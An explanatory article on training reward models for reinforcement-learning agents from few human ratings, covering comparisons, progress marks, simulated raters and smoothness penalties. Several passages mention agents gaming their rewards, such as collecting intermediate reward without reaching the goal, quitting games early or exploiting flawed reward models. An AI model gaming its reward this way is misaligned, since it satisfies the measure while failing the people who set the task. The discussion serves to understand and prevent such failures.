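# Training reward models for agents from few human ratings

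## Learning a reward from a few ratings of an agent's behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For most other tasks, nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour, so researchers ask people to judge samples of what the agent does and train a reward model on those judgements. The reward model is a function that scores the agent's behaviour in place of the raters. This approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is limited by human time, since people can look at only a small fraction of what an agent does in training. A family of methods uses these few judgements to estimate rewards for the rest by making assumptions about how reward varies.

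### From recorded behaviour to a trained policy

For example, a robot arm might have to put a block in a box. Its state at any instant consists of its joint angles, how far its gripper is open, and the positions of the block and box. An action is the motor command the arm issues in that state, and the state and action together make one step. If the arm acts ten times a second for twenty seconds, it takes 200 steps. A sequence of steps is a trajectory, and a complete run, from the starting position to success or time-out, is an episode. Raters often watch only a segment, which is a clip of a second or two. The arm's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, in practice a neural network.

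Reward belongs to a single step. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory τ gives its return,

R(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ),

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. Reward and value often come apart. Closing the gripper on the block may earn no reward at all, yet the next state has a high value, because the arm can now carry the block to the box.

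An engineer could write r by hand, for example by rewarding the arm for bringing the block close to the box. But an arm that presses the block against the outside wall of the box would then collect nearly full reward forever. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists real cases of this problem, including agents that accumulate intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid penalties. Having a person enter a reward at every step also fails, because people find it hard to give consistent numbers and the agent needs far more of them than anyone could supply (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*).

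So the work runs in three stages:

1. The arm acts, at first more or less at random, and the computer stores the trajectories.
2. Raters label some of the stored behaviour, and a learning algorithm fits the reward model to their labels.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as it can.

The third stage produces new trajectories, so most systems repeat the loop several times. They use far more training steps than labels. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, for example, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained each simulated walking figure for 500,000 steps using 1,000 labelled pairs of clips, collected in ten rounds of 100.

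### Four kinds of label

A label is one judgement used in training. The label budget is the number of labels a project can collect, or the amount of human time it can spend collecting them. A label's value depends heavily on its kind.

A step rating judges one action in one state. For example, a rater might press "good" when the gripper closes on the block. Step ratings are tedious to give but easy to learn from, because it is clear which step the rater meant. However, "good" could either describe the reward for that step or predict that the step will lead to success, which is closer to value. According to the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, TAMER (2009) treats such feedback as the long-run value of the action under the best possible policy, while COACH (2017) treats it as how much better the action was than what the agent's current policy would do on average.

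With an episode rating, the rater watches the whole run and gives it one mark, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good", or just success or failure. The rater sees everything in context and can judge how good the run was in absolute terms. But every step gets the same mark, even if a robot arm fumbled for the first 150 of 200 steps and then did something clever. Working out which steps earned the mark is the credit assignment problem. Rating shorter segments makes this problem smaller but doesn't remove it.

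With progress marks, the rater plays the recording and marks the moments when the arm gets nearer to its goal or slips back, for instance when it drops the block. In reward sketching, a denser variant from 2020, the rater draws a curve of progress with the mouse while the recording plays. Marks at single moments show when a change happened, which an episode rating cannot do, but not how large it was. An unmarked stretch may mean that nothing changed or that the rater missed a change. The researchers who introduced such marks in 2022 also warned, according to the survey, that raters may favour short-term actions that are easy to judge and fail to convey what matters over a longer stretch.

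Research on control tasks has most commonly used pairwise comparisons, in which the rater sees two clips and picks the better one. A strict choice carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show how much better the chosen clip was. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add that a rater who sees two poor clips cannot report that both are bad.

Comparisons may not be easier for raters than ratings are, though the literature often assumes so. According to the survey, comparisons are generally easier to supply and less biased and inconsistent. White and colleagues found rating easier when 20 people spent half an hour with each method. Participants produced about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and they reported that comparing was more demanding. Part of the gap arises because each comparison requires watching two clips. Participants watched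 about 17 clips a minute when comparing, more than when rating. The ratings also had only two classes, the fewest possible. The study is good evidence that two-class ratings are quick, but it doesn't show how many ratings one comparison is worth, which is a separate problem in measuring label efficiency.

### How a comparison becomes a number

To train on comparisons, one needs a link between the rater's choice and the rewards the model predicts. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

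P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(R(A) − R(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of clip A. Suppose the arm lifts the block in clip A and knocks it over in clip B, and the reward model gives the clips returns of 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that the rater will choose A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model predicted for the rater's choice. This loss is 0.20 if the rater picks A and 1.70 if the rater picks B, so an unexpected answer changes the model much more than an expected one.

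Two limits follow from the algebra. First, the probability depends only on the difference between the returns, so returns of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82%. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point. This can matter later if the episode ends when the block lands in the box, because a reward model that is positive everywhere then rewards the arm for delaying. Second, R(A) is a sum, so the training signal from one comparison falls equally on each step of the clip. The model can separate useful steps from idle ones only after many comparisons in which they appear in different combinations.

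Some noise in the answers helps in learning the reward. A rater who never errs reveals only the order of the clips. If a rater errs more often when two clips are close in reward, as the formula assumes, the error rate also indicates how far apart they are.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

Papers in this area describe their labels as sparse in two senses. One is that each episode carries few marks: the rater flags three moments out of 200 steps and leaves the rest blank. The other is that there are few labels in total. DeepMind's collection of some five million progress marks was sparse in the first sense only. A laboratory that rates every step of five episodes, and nothing else, has the second kind of sparsity without the first. (Reinforcement learning also speaks of "sparse reward" where the task itself pays out at only a few steps. That is a property of the task and has nothing to do with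 how many labels anyone collected.)

When every episode has a few labels, a method can estimate each missing reward from labels seconds before and after it in the same episode. When there are few labels in total, most episodes have none, and the method has to infer their rewards from other episodes. Success in the first case is therefore weak evidence that a method will succeed in the second.

### What unlabelled behaviour can add

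Semi-supervised learning means learning from a few labelled items and many unlabelled ones. Every system described so far does this in a loose sense, because its policy trains on plenty of behaviour that nobody rated. In the stricter sense, which is the one that matters for reducing the number of labels needed, the unlabelled behaviour also helps determine the rewards.

Ten thousand recordings of the arm show where it tends to go and which states follow which, but not whether a block in the box is a good thing. Someone who wanted the block kept out of the box could start from the same recordings. Unlabelled data can therefore help only through an assumption that ties it to labelled data, such as that reward changes little from one step to the next, that similar states earn similar reward, or that a rule or a model can guess the label of an unrated run well enough. If the assumption fits the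 task, a single rating informs the reward of many steps, but if it doesn't, a wrong reward spreads just as widely. For example, a block balanced on the rim of the box and a block just inside it are only a centimetre apart, so a method that assumes similar states earn similar reward may rate both as successes when only the block inside is one.

Metcalf and colleagues also trained their reward model to predict how the simulated world moves from one state to the next, using the unlabelled steps the agent had stored. This reduces the number of labels needed to the extent that whatever helps to predict the next state also helps to predict the reward. That assumption, which can be easy to overlook, is plausible for a walking figure but need not hold elsewhere.

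Methods also differ in which states they can score. Transductive inference fills in the missing labels of a fixed dataset. Given 10,000 recorded steps and 50 ratings, it returns rewards for the other 9,950 steps but can't score a state outside the dataset. Inductive inference learns a function that scores any state, including ones the arm has never visited. One can easily combine the two by filling in the missing labels first and then fitting a function to the completed dataset.

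Whether a project needs filled-in rewards or a reward function depends on how it trains the policy. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so filled-in rewards are enough. In online reinforcement learning, the agent keeps acting as it learns and reaches new states that need scores, so it needs a function. Some authors also use "offline" and "online" to describe the labels. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) call feedback offline when the reward model trains on a fixed set of labelled trajectories, though the agent that later trains on this reward model may still learn online.

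### The simulated rater

Most experiments in this field involve no human raters. Researchers pick a benchmark that already has a reward function, hide that function from the agent, and use it in a short program to generate the feedback a person would have given. To simulate a comparison, the program picks the clip with the higher true return. To simulate a rating, White and colleagues divided the range of possible returns into equal bands and gave each clip the number of its band.

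There are practical reasons to simulate human ratings from a known reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, judged real human input prohibitive because it makes it impossible to test candidate algorithms quickly. A known reward also provides a way to measure how good the finished policy is, which is missing when the only standard is a person's own judgement. Studies with real people are small by comparison. *CRED* (2026), a method for choosing which comparisons to ask about, was tested with 25 people and six comparisons per task, and the study left out one rival method to avoid tiring the participants.

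A program that always picks the clip with the higher return is more accurate than a human rater, so Lee and colleagues built errors into their simulated teacher. It can choose at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, weight the end of a clip more than its beginning, skip a pair when both clips are poor, declare near-equal clips a tie, or give the wrong answer one time in ten. The two algorithms they tested often did badly once the teacher could give wrong labels. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts this simulated teacher to good-or-bad labels on single clips.

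But each simulated answer depends only on the clips in front of the teacher. It makes no difference how many clips came before or what they looked like, and so several things that happen to people cannot happen in the simulation:

- Delay. People take seconds or minutes to answer. In one well-known experiment from 2017, a rater who strayed from the usual schedule disrupted the training run.
- Fatigue. Answers get worse as a session wears on, so the clips shown last get the worst labels.
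- Judging by what came before. After twenty failed grasps, a clumsy success looks excellent. Kharyal and colleagues designed their method to let the rating classes shift during training, because raters adjust their standards as the agent improves.
- Inconsistency that does not follow the formula. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined human scores of language-model answers and found that the typical annotator often gives similar items scores at least 15 points apart. Those are texts, and whether people are as erratic about robot clips is an open question.

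Metcalf and colleagues compared human labels with those of a perfect simulated rater. They showed each pair of clips to 50 people, took the majority answer, and trained figures to stand, walk and run on either the human or the simulated labels. Performance was nearly identical until the last round of labels. After that round, the figures trained on human labels reached 61% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward when standing, 80% when walking and 53% when running. Those trained on simulated labels reached 96%, 91% and 60%. They attribute the gap to people's difficulty in telling clips apart once the behaviour is nearly right. In the first round, when the figures were mostly flailing, human labels had produced the better policies.

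That comparison somewhat disadvantages the human raters, because the score is the same reward function that generated the simulated labels. But it also favours them, because few projects can afford 50 opinions per question. On balance, it supports using simulated raters to compare methods early in training, but gives reason to doubt such comparisons near the end.

The missing errors are probably more serious than the figures for walking suggest when a method applies a few labels to a lot of unrated behaviour. Independent errors tend to cancel out over many labels, but a tired rater's errors are biased in the same direction for a whole run of clips. A method that extends each rating to hundreds of unrated steps also extends that bias to them.

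## Assuming that reward changes little from one step to the next

A robot arm that acts ten times a second moves only slightly between steps, so a rating of one step is probably about right for the steps around it. Temporal smoothness is the assumption that reward differs little between consecutive steps of a trajectory. A method that relies on it needs only the order of the steps and doesn't have to measure how similar two states are. Many ordinary tasks violate the assumption, and how much harm this does depends on how they violate it.

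### How far one rating reaches

Write r(t) for the reward at step t of a recorded run. The reward is temporally smooth with bound L if

|r(t+1) − r(t)| ≤ L for every t.

If the reward changes by at most L from one step to the next, it changes by at most kL over k steps. Suppose a rater gives the exact reward of one step and a program copies that number to the neighbouring steps. The error k steps away is at most kL, so every step within e/L steps of the rated one has an error of at most e.

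In a run of 1,000 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, L = 0.01 and a tolerated error of e = 0.1, each rating covers its own step and the ten on either side, or 21 steps in total. So 48 evenly spaced ratings are enough for the whole run (1,000/21 ≈ 47.6). Drawing a straight line between neighbouring ratings instead of copying the nearest one doesn't improve this guarantee, because the reward could rise and fall between two equal ratings.

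The calculation assumes that the rater makes no errors. If each rating can be wrong by 0.05, only half of the 0.1 tolerance remains for change over time, so each rating covers 11 steps and the run needs 91 ratings. If ratings can be wrong by more than 0.1, no number of ratings gives the guarantee.

A run of T steps needs roughly TL/(2e) ratings. For a given e, the number of ratings therefore depends on TL, the most that the reward could move over the run, rather than on T alone. If an arm issued 100 commands a second instead of 10, it would record 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 in the same time, but a smoothly changing reward would move only a tenth as far at each step, so about 50 ratings would still be enough. A reward that jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step has L = 1 at any recording speed, so with e = 0.1 each rating covers only its own step.

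Nobody knows L in advance for a real task. A team could estimate it by rating every step of a few runs, but if nothing broke in those runs, the estimate wouldn't account for breakages. The learning methods therefore penalise changes in the predicted reward instead of bounding them, and balance this penalty against fitting the labels.

### Filling the gap between two ratings

A common penalty is the sum of squared differences. Suppose a rater has rated two steps of a run, and a program chooses the values in between to minimise

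Σₜ (r(t+1) − r(t))².

Each unrated value r(t) appears in just two terms of the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to r(t) to zero gives

2(r(t) − r(t−1)) − 2(r(t+1) − r(t)) = 0, so r(t) = (r(t−1) + r(t+1)) / 2.

Every inferred value is the average of its two neighbours. All the differences are therefore equal, and the values lie on a straight line between the ratings. After the last rating each step has nothing to pull it away from the step before, so the program copies the last rating to the end of the run. (Methods that average over a graph apply the same rule to similar states instead of consecutive steps.)

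If the rater gives step 0 a rating of 0 and step 4 a rating of 1, the inferred rewards for steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The penalty for this steady rise is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, while rewards that stay at 0 and jump to 1 at step 4 have a penalty of 1. If the true reward rises steadily, all five rewards are correct even though the rater rated only two steps.

But suppose the true reward is 0 until the final success. The mean squared error on the three inferred steps is then (0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.5625)/3, or about 0.29, whereas guessing 0 for all three would give no error. The inferred rewards also raise the run's return from 1 to 2.5. An agent trained on them could linger at step 3, like the arm that presses the block against the outside of its box.

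When the reward model is a neural network, the penalty is added to its training loss. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) does this in LEOPARD, a method that learns from comparisons and demonstrations. The penalty is the mean squared difference between consecutive predicted rewards. It is computed over full recorded runs rather than the short clips used in the comparisons, so behaviour that nobody compared also helps determine the reward. The penalty also affects how the model divides a clip's total reward among its steps, which a single comparison doesn't determine.

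Brown and colleagues report that the term worked well in practice and made the reward easier for the agent to learn from, but they report no experiment without it. LEOPARD as a whole beat two rival methods on four simulated tasks, with comparisons and demonstrations generated from the true reward. In one task, Cliff Walking, the agent loses one point for an ordinary step and 100 for a step over the edge. The method evidently learned this task despite the abrupt penalty. However, when generating comparisons, the researchers helped the simulated rater by replacing the sparse reward for reaching the goal with one that varied with distance, and kept only the cliff penalty abrupt.

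### Absolute differences: SPLASH

Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, wanted to learn rewards for long games between opponents. Comparing complete games step by step would be slow, so they kept only one state in every 40, which is one every four seconds at the simulator's ten updates a second. They worried that the rewards of the discarded states would then be arbitrary, and added two smoothness penalties to the usual comparison loss. For one trajectory these are:

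- first differences: Σₜ |r(t+1) − r(t)|
- second differences: Σₜ |r(t+2) − 2r(t+1) + r(t)|

The first sum measures how much the reward rises and falls. The second measures how sharply its slope changes. SPLASH divides each sum by its number of terms, then multiplies the first average by 10 and the second by 20.

The five-step example shows why one penalty isn't enough. The ramp 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 has four first differences of 0.25, which add up to 1. The jump 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 has three differences of 0 and one of 1, which also add up to 1. Any path that climbs from 0 to 1 without turning back gets the same score, so the absolute first-difference penalty discourages wobbling but cannot tell a ramp from a jump. (The squared version can, because squaring makes one large change cost more than several small ones.)

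The second differences of the ramp are all 0, while those of the jump are 0, 0 and 1. With SPLASH's averaging and weights, the first penalty is 2.5 for both paths, and the second is 0 for the ramp and about 6.7 for the jump. A jump in the middle of the run, such as 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, doubles the second penalty because the slope changes twice, once when the reward rises and once when it levels off. SPLASH's penalties therefore strongly favor gradual rewards, and the model will learn a sudden one only if the comparisons provide good evidence for it.

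Crowley and colleagues tested their method on a simulated game of capture-the-flag between two teams of two boats. A person played 50 games by choosing manoeuvres such as "attack" and "guard", and a program learned to imitate those choices. The researchers then made the program choose at random in 50% to 100% of its decisions and ranked its games by the amount of randomness, assuming that more randomness means worse play. They dropped any pair of games whose ranking contradicted the results or scores. No person rated or compared the games.

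SPLASH's predicted returns followed the true scores much more closely than those of D-REX, an earlier method that also ranks runs by injected noise. This held even for games better than any in the training data. In a plot of one game, SPLASH's reward rose when the agent's team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did, while D-REX's was mostly noise.

The evidence for the smoothness penalties is thin. In one test, the researchers removed both penalties together and compared the reward curves with and without them for a single game. The curve was noisier without them, but penalizing changes would smooth almost any curve, whether or not it made the curve more accurate. They didn't test the first- and second-difference penalties separately or train a policy on the learned reward. The real boats won one game, lost one and drew one on the Charles River in Boston, but they ran the imitation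 policy, so those games don't test the reward model either.

### A latch, a glass and a single command

Smoothing may suit capture-the-flag better than tasks in which success depends on a single moment, because a boat has to travel for some time before it can capture anything.

Suppose the arm must shut a door. The door's angle shrinks steadily, but the latch catches only in the last few millimetres, and a door resting against the latch can swing open again. If the reward is 1 whenever the door is latched, the reward switches from 0 to 1 in one step and stays there. A straight line between an early rating of 0 and a late rating of 1 gives substantial reward for a door that is nearly shut but still unlatched.

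A robot's gripper can break a glass within a step or two. Whether the reward then stays low or drops only briefly depends on what the project asks its raters to judge. If they judge the state of the glass, the reward stays low. If they judge each action for the harm it does, only the step that broke the glass gets a bad rating, and sweeping up afterwards may get a good one.

The third example is a software agent that runs a long series of commands, one of which deletes the only copy of a folder. The commands just before and after it may be harmless listings of files. If the rater rates the listings but skips the deletion, interpolation gives the deletion the same harmless rating. If the rater gives the deletion −1, and the nearest other ratings are zeros ten steps away on either side, interpolation gives the neighbouring listings −0.9, and the agent learns to avoid listing files.

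A reward that changes abruptly can still take few ratings to find. Suppose the door starts a 1,000-step run unlatched, ends it latched and switches only once. The rater first judges the middle step. If the door is latched there, the switch happened in the first half, and otherwise in the second. Repeating this on the remaining half locates the exact step in about ten ratings, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. That is far fewer than the 48 ratings in the smooth case, and it gives the reward at every step exactly.

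This search depends on choosing which step to rate next after seeing the last rating, and on the reward switching only once. If the door latched, sprang open and latched again, the search would find one of the changes and miss the others. One wrong answer also sends it into the wrong half. A rater who is wrong one time in ten gets all ten answers right only 35% of the time. Asking three raters each time and taking the majority raises this to about 75% if their errors are independent, but requires 30 ratings.

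None of this works for a one-step spike. A rating of 0 at the middle step doesn't show whether the deletion happened earlier or later, so it rules out only that step instead of half the run. In 1,000 steps, 48 evenly spaced ratings have a 4.8% chance of landing on a spike at a random position, and a rater could look at 999 steps without seeing it. Raters could still search by halving if they judged whether anything was deleted during a clip, but watching clips of 500 steps, then 250, then 125 and so on would take about as long as watching the whole run.

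### Spikes that disappear even with full labels

Reward models can fail even when no ratings are missing. In *DreamSmooth*, Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) studied agents that learn a model of their world and plan with it. The simulator labeled every step with its reward, but the reward models still failed to predict many one-step rewards, such as a large bonus at the moment a block first touches a bin.

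This happens because the usual squared-error loss can penalize a mistimed spike more than a missed one. Suppose the true reward is 1 at one step and 0 elsewhere. A model that predicts the spike one step too early makes two errors of 1, for a total loss of 2, while a model that predicts 0 throughout makes only one, for a loss of 1. Predicting no reward at all can therefore be safer when the camera image doesn't show the exact moment of contact.

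To address this, they smoothed the training labels. If each spike becomes nine steps of 1/9, a prediction that is one step early now has a lower loss (about 0.02) than predicting 0 throughout (about 0.11). Unlike interpolation between ratings, this smoothing also keeps the run's total reward the same, so a return of 1 doesn't become 2.5.

Smoothing helped on three simulated tasks with a robot arm, a robot hand and a wheel loader, each with three training runs. In Crafter, a survival game with many one-off achievements, the reward model detected 15 of 19 achievements more often with smoothing. But when smoothing spread rewards both backwards and forwards in time, the agent played worse than without it. Lee and colleagues suspect that false positives were the cause. To predict reward shortly before an achievement, the model has to predict whether the agent will complete it, and it sometimes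 rewards attempts that fail. Spreading rewards only to later steps avoids this problem and did not cause the same loss of performance.

A more recent paper, *SLOPE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, however, found no significant gain from adding this kind of smoothing to a different learning system on tasks with very rare rewards. In a hard task such as picking an object out of a hole, the agent seldom reaches any reward, so there is little to smooth. Missing human ratings limit smoothing in much the same way, because it only spreads existing ratings and can't supply the missing rating for a success or a breakage.

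### Smooth value without smooth reward

A reward given only at success jumps in a single step, but the value of the states before it may rise gradually. Suppose the arm is certain to succeed, success pays 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The value k steps before success is then 0.99ᵏ, which is 0.37 at 100 steps, 0.90 at ten steps and 1 at success. Consecutive values up to success differ by at most 1 − γ = 0.01. The value therefore meets the same bound, L = 0.01, that made 48 ratings enough for 1,000 steps, although the reward itself has L = 1.

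This probably explains some of the appeal of temporal smoothness. A rater asked how well the arm is doing will tend to give higher marks as the block gets closer to the box, and those marks resemble value more than reward. Interpolating between them is reasonable, but using them as rewards would again encourage the arm to linger. Using only the change from one mark to the next as the reward avoids this. On the five-step ramp, the agent then gets 0.25 four times, for the correct total of 1.

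Value isn't always smooth either. It jumps when an event suddenly changes the expected future reward, which may happen before the reward itself changes. The value of carrying a glass falls when the glass slips, but the penalty comes only when it hits the floor. The command that deletes the folder immediately lowers the value.

Thodoroff, Pineau and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Regularization in Markov Decision Process*, analysed what smoothing does to value estimates. A standard algorithm estimates the value of a state as its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. They replaced part of the next state's value with that of the previous state:

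v(sₜ) = E[ r(sₜ) + γ((1 − β) v(sₜ₊₁) + β v(sₜ₋₁)) ],

where E denotes an average over the states that may come before and after, and β sets the amount of smoothing. This made the estimates less variable but biased them. In a small artificial world with ten states and random rewards, the bias shrank as the researchers made the rewards of temporally close states more alike.

They also proved that the bias vanishes if the process is reversible, meaning that a recording of it would look statistically the same played backwards. A random walk between rooms can be reversible, but a glass that breaks and never mends is not, because the reversed recording would show the pieces assembling themselves. Irreversible events can therefore bias smoothed values as well as smoothed rewards.

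### Scoring an answer before it is finished

A recent method for language models was designed to smooth value. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The usual reward model learns from comparisons between complete answers, and training uses only its score at the last token. The model also produces a score at every earlier token, but nothing in training makes those scores meaningful.

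Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, proposes training the score rₖ after token k to equal the expected final score, given the text so far. The method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, adds two regularisers, or penalty terms, to the comparison loss:

- lookahead consistency: Σₖ (rₖ − [r_K])², where r_K is the score at the last token
- smoothness: Σₖ (rₖ₋₁ − [rₖ])²

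The square brackets mark a stop-gradient. Training treats the bracketed score as a fixed target and adjusts only the other one.

The lookahead term is a squared error, so it is smallest when the score for each beginning is the average final score of the answers that start that way. If 70% of the answers with a certain beginning end with a score of 2 and the other 30% with −1, the best score for that beginning is 1.1. The smoothness term is smallest at the same scores, but it works one token at a time. It makes each score the average of the possible next scores. Because this holds at every token up to the last, each score is also the average of the possible final scores. The two terms correspond to the two standard ways of learning values in reinforcement learning. The lookahead term matches Monte Carlo learning, which uses the final outcome as the target, and the smoothness term matches temporal-difference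 learning, which uses the next estimate.

Without the stop-gradient, training would move both scores in each pair, and the minimiser would set each score halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. This is the neighbour-averaging rule that produces a ramp between two ratings. With the stop-gradient, the ideal score can stay flat and then jump. If an answer's quality depends entirely on a number that the model has yet to write, and good and bad outcomes are equally likely, the score should stay halfway between good and bad until the number appears. In one of Nikulkov's examples, a list of Fibonacci numbers contains 10 instead of 8, and the score drops sharply at the wrong number.

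Nikulkov trained the reward models on 90% of a public set of 80,000 comparisons. On the remaining pairs, he tested how often a model could pick the better answer after seeing only the first half of each answer. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete answers stayed at about 93.5%. Small models gained less. Accuracy for one with 1.7 billion parameters rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%.

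Unlike the SPLASH and LEOPARD experiments, this one tested the smoothness term separately. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter model. The last row comes from the main experiment, where the unregularised model scored 51.1% on half answers.

| Regulariser and weight | Accuracy from half answers | Accuracy from full answers | Mean squared change per token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 53.4% | 92.6% | 7.98 |
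| Smoothness, 0.1 | 61.1% | 92.4% | 0.05 |
| Smoothness, 3 | 82.1% | 91.5% | 0.01 |
| Lookahead, 0.01 | 77.9% | 92.7% | 0.65 |
| Smoothness, 0.1, and lookahead, 0.01 | 84.7% | 92.5% | 0.06 |

A smoothness weight of 0.1 removed more than 99% of the jumpiness in the scores but raised accuracy on half answers by less than eight points. The lookahead term produced far more accurate scores, even though they were much jumpier. A smooth reward curve is therefore poor evidence that the rewards are correct, which is a reason to rely less on the plots in the SPLASH ablation. A much larger smoothness weight did produce accurate scores, but it lowered accuracy on complete answers by about one point.

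Nikulkov also trained a version on mathematical solutions with labels for the final answer only, and tested it on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first wrong step in a solution. It scored 44.9 on F1, a combined measure of accuracy on correct and faulty solutions, against 43.2 for the best competing model trained on final-answer labels. A model of similar size trained with labels for individual steps scored 73.5, so on this task learning about steps from outcomes is a weak substitute for good step labels.

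The scores also only approximate the expected values they should equal. Their errors are correlated with the scores, which shows that the models don't use all the information in the text. The score also often jumps at the token that ends the answer, because until then the answer could still continue and go wrong. The expected value also depends on which policy writes the rest, since a beginning that usually leads to a good answer from one policy may lead to a bad one from another. This effect may be mild in practice, because in a reinforcement learning test a frozen model still worked well as a value estimate while the policy changed.

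All these experiments used text tokens, where the model can read everything written so far, while a robot's camera may not show whether the latch has caught. The experiments also held the number of comparisons fixed, so they show that the same labels can yield useful scores at more points, but not that a project could collect fewer labels.

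## Ratings of progress and setback

People watching a robot arm can usually tell whether it is closer to its goal than it was five seconds ago, even if they couldn't score either moment numerically. Several kinds of label require only this judgement. Raters compare moments within one episode, so they never have to compare a run that started with the block nearby to one that started with it in a far corner.

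### Drawing a curve over a video

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) introduced reward sketching, which produces the densest labels of this kind, in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. The rater draws a curve of the robot's progress from 0 to 1 and can drag the video back and forth while drawing. Values in a band at the top mean that the robot has achieved the goal. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute.

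Raters mostly agreed on which of two moments in an episode was better, but often disagreed about the overall scale of the curve. The researchers therefore didn't train the reward model to reproduce the heights. Their training loss enforces two weaker rules:

- If the sketch is more than 0.2 higher at frame A than at frame B of the same episode, the predicted reward should be at least 0.1 higher at A.
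- The predicted reward should be at least 0.9 where the sketch is above 0.85, which counts as success, and at most 0.7 where it is below.

The loss is the amount by which the model misses each target. If the model predicts 0.50 for the better frame and 0.45 for the worse one, the ranking loss is 0.45 − 0.50 + 0.1 = 0.05. This loss falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.1. The success rule has ten times the weight of the ranking rule. The success rule matters because the robot receives the predicted level as its reward at every step. Without a clear gap between "nearly done" and "done", a robot that stopped just short of the goal would lose almost no reward.

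Human raters sketched 894 episodes for lifting a green block, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth. Most episodes lasted 200 steps, or 20 seconds. At 200 frames a minute, sketching the largest set would take about 20 hours. The reward model then scored all of the more than 36,000 stored episodes, and a policy learned from them offline. On the real robot, with a human operator judging success, the policy lifted familiar blocks in 80% of trials and stacked them in 60%. With unseen green objects, the success rates were 50% and 40%. The policy lifted the cloth in 74% of 50 trials.

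The episodes that nobody had sketched were essential. Policies trained only on recordings of their own task failed in almost every trial. The extra recordings gave the policy more behaviour to learn from, but the rewards still came from the sketches.

The early reward models also gave high rewards to some undesired behaviour, which the policies exploited. A rater then sketched some of these episodes and the team retrained the model, typically two or three times per task. Some of the labelling budget must therefore be kept for behaviour that appears only after training has begun.

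Cabi and colleagues expect sketching to be difficult for cyclic tasks such as walking and for tasks where variable speed matters. A walking robot returns to nearly the same pose with every stride, so it is unclear whether the curve should rise and fall with the legs or climb steadily even though the frames look alike. Speed is hard to judge when the rater is dragging the video back and forth.

### Marking moments instead of drawing a curve

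A rater can save effort by marking only the moments when something changes. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team collected such marks for agents in a simulated house (Abramson, Ahuja et al., 2022, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A person gave the agent instructions or asked it questions for five minutes. Other people later browsed the recordings and placed positive and negative marks.

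Raters placed a positive mark when the agent completed an instruction or made progress toward completing it. They placed a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck and entering the bedroom were positive, while picking up another object was negative.

The reward model learns a utility U(t), a score of how good the situation is at time t, given everything the agent has seen and heard so far. To train it, the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model applies the usual formula for comparing two clips to two moments of the same episode. Suppose the utilities are u₁ at the earlier moment and u₂ at the later one. The loss depends on the marks between them:

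| Marks between the two moments | Loss | Effect on the later utility |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive | −ln sigmoid(u₂ − u₁) | Rises above the earlier one |
| Only negative | −ln sigmoid(u₁ − u₂) | Falls below the earlier one |
| Both kinds | None | No effect |
| None | C(u₂ − u₁)² | Moves towards the earlier one |

C is a constant that sets the weight of the last row. Suppose the arm picks up a block at 10 seconds and drops it at 20, and the rater marks both events. The pair at 5 and 15 seconds has only a positive mark between them, so training raises the utility at 15 seconds. The pair at 15 and 25 seconds has only a negative mark, so training lowers the utility at 25 seconds. The moments at 12 and 18 seconds have no mark between them, so they should have equal utility.

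Training ignores the pair at 5 and 25 seconds because it has one progress mark and one setback mark. Marks give a direction but no size, so these two don't show whether the drop cancelled all or only part of the progress from the grasp. The model has to infer this from other evidence, such as the scene after the drop looking much like the scene before the grasp.

### What an unmarked stretch means

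The penalty C(u₂ − u₁)² is a smoothness assumption about utility, whereas the temporal smoothness in the previous section applied to reward. It is stricter than a penalty on neighbouring steps alone, because it applies to every pair of moments in an unmarked stretch. On the five-step ramp from 0 to 1, the squared differences between neighbours add up to 0.25, but those between all ten pairs add up to 3.125. The penalty therefore discourages slow drift as well as sudden jumps, so utility should stay level between marks and change at them.

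The model treats an unmarked stretch as one where nothing changed. This is reasonable if raters mark every important event. But if a rater looks away while the arm drops the block, that stretch also goes unmarked, and training pushes the utilities before and after the drop closer together.

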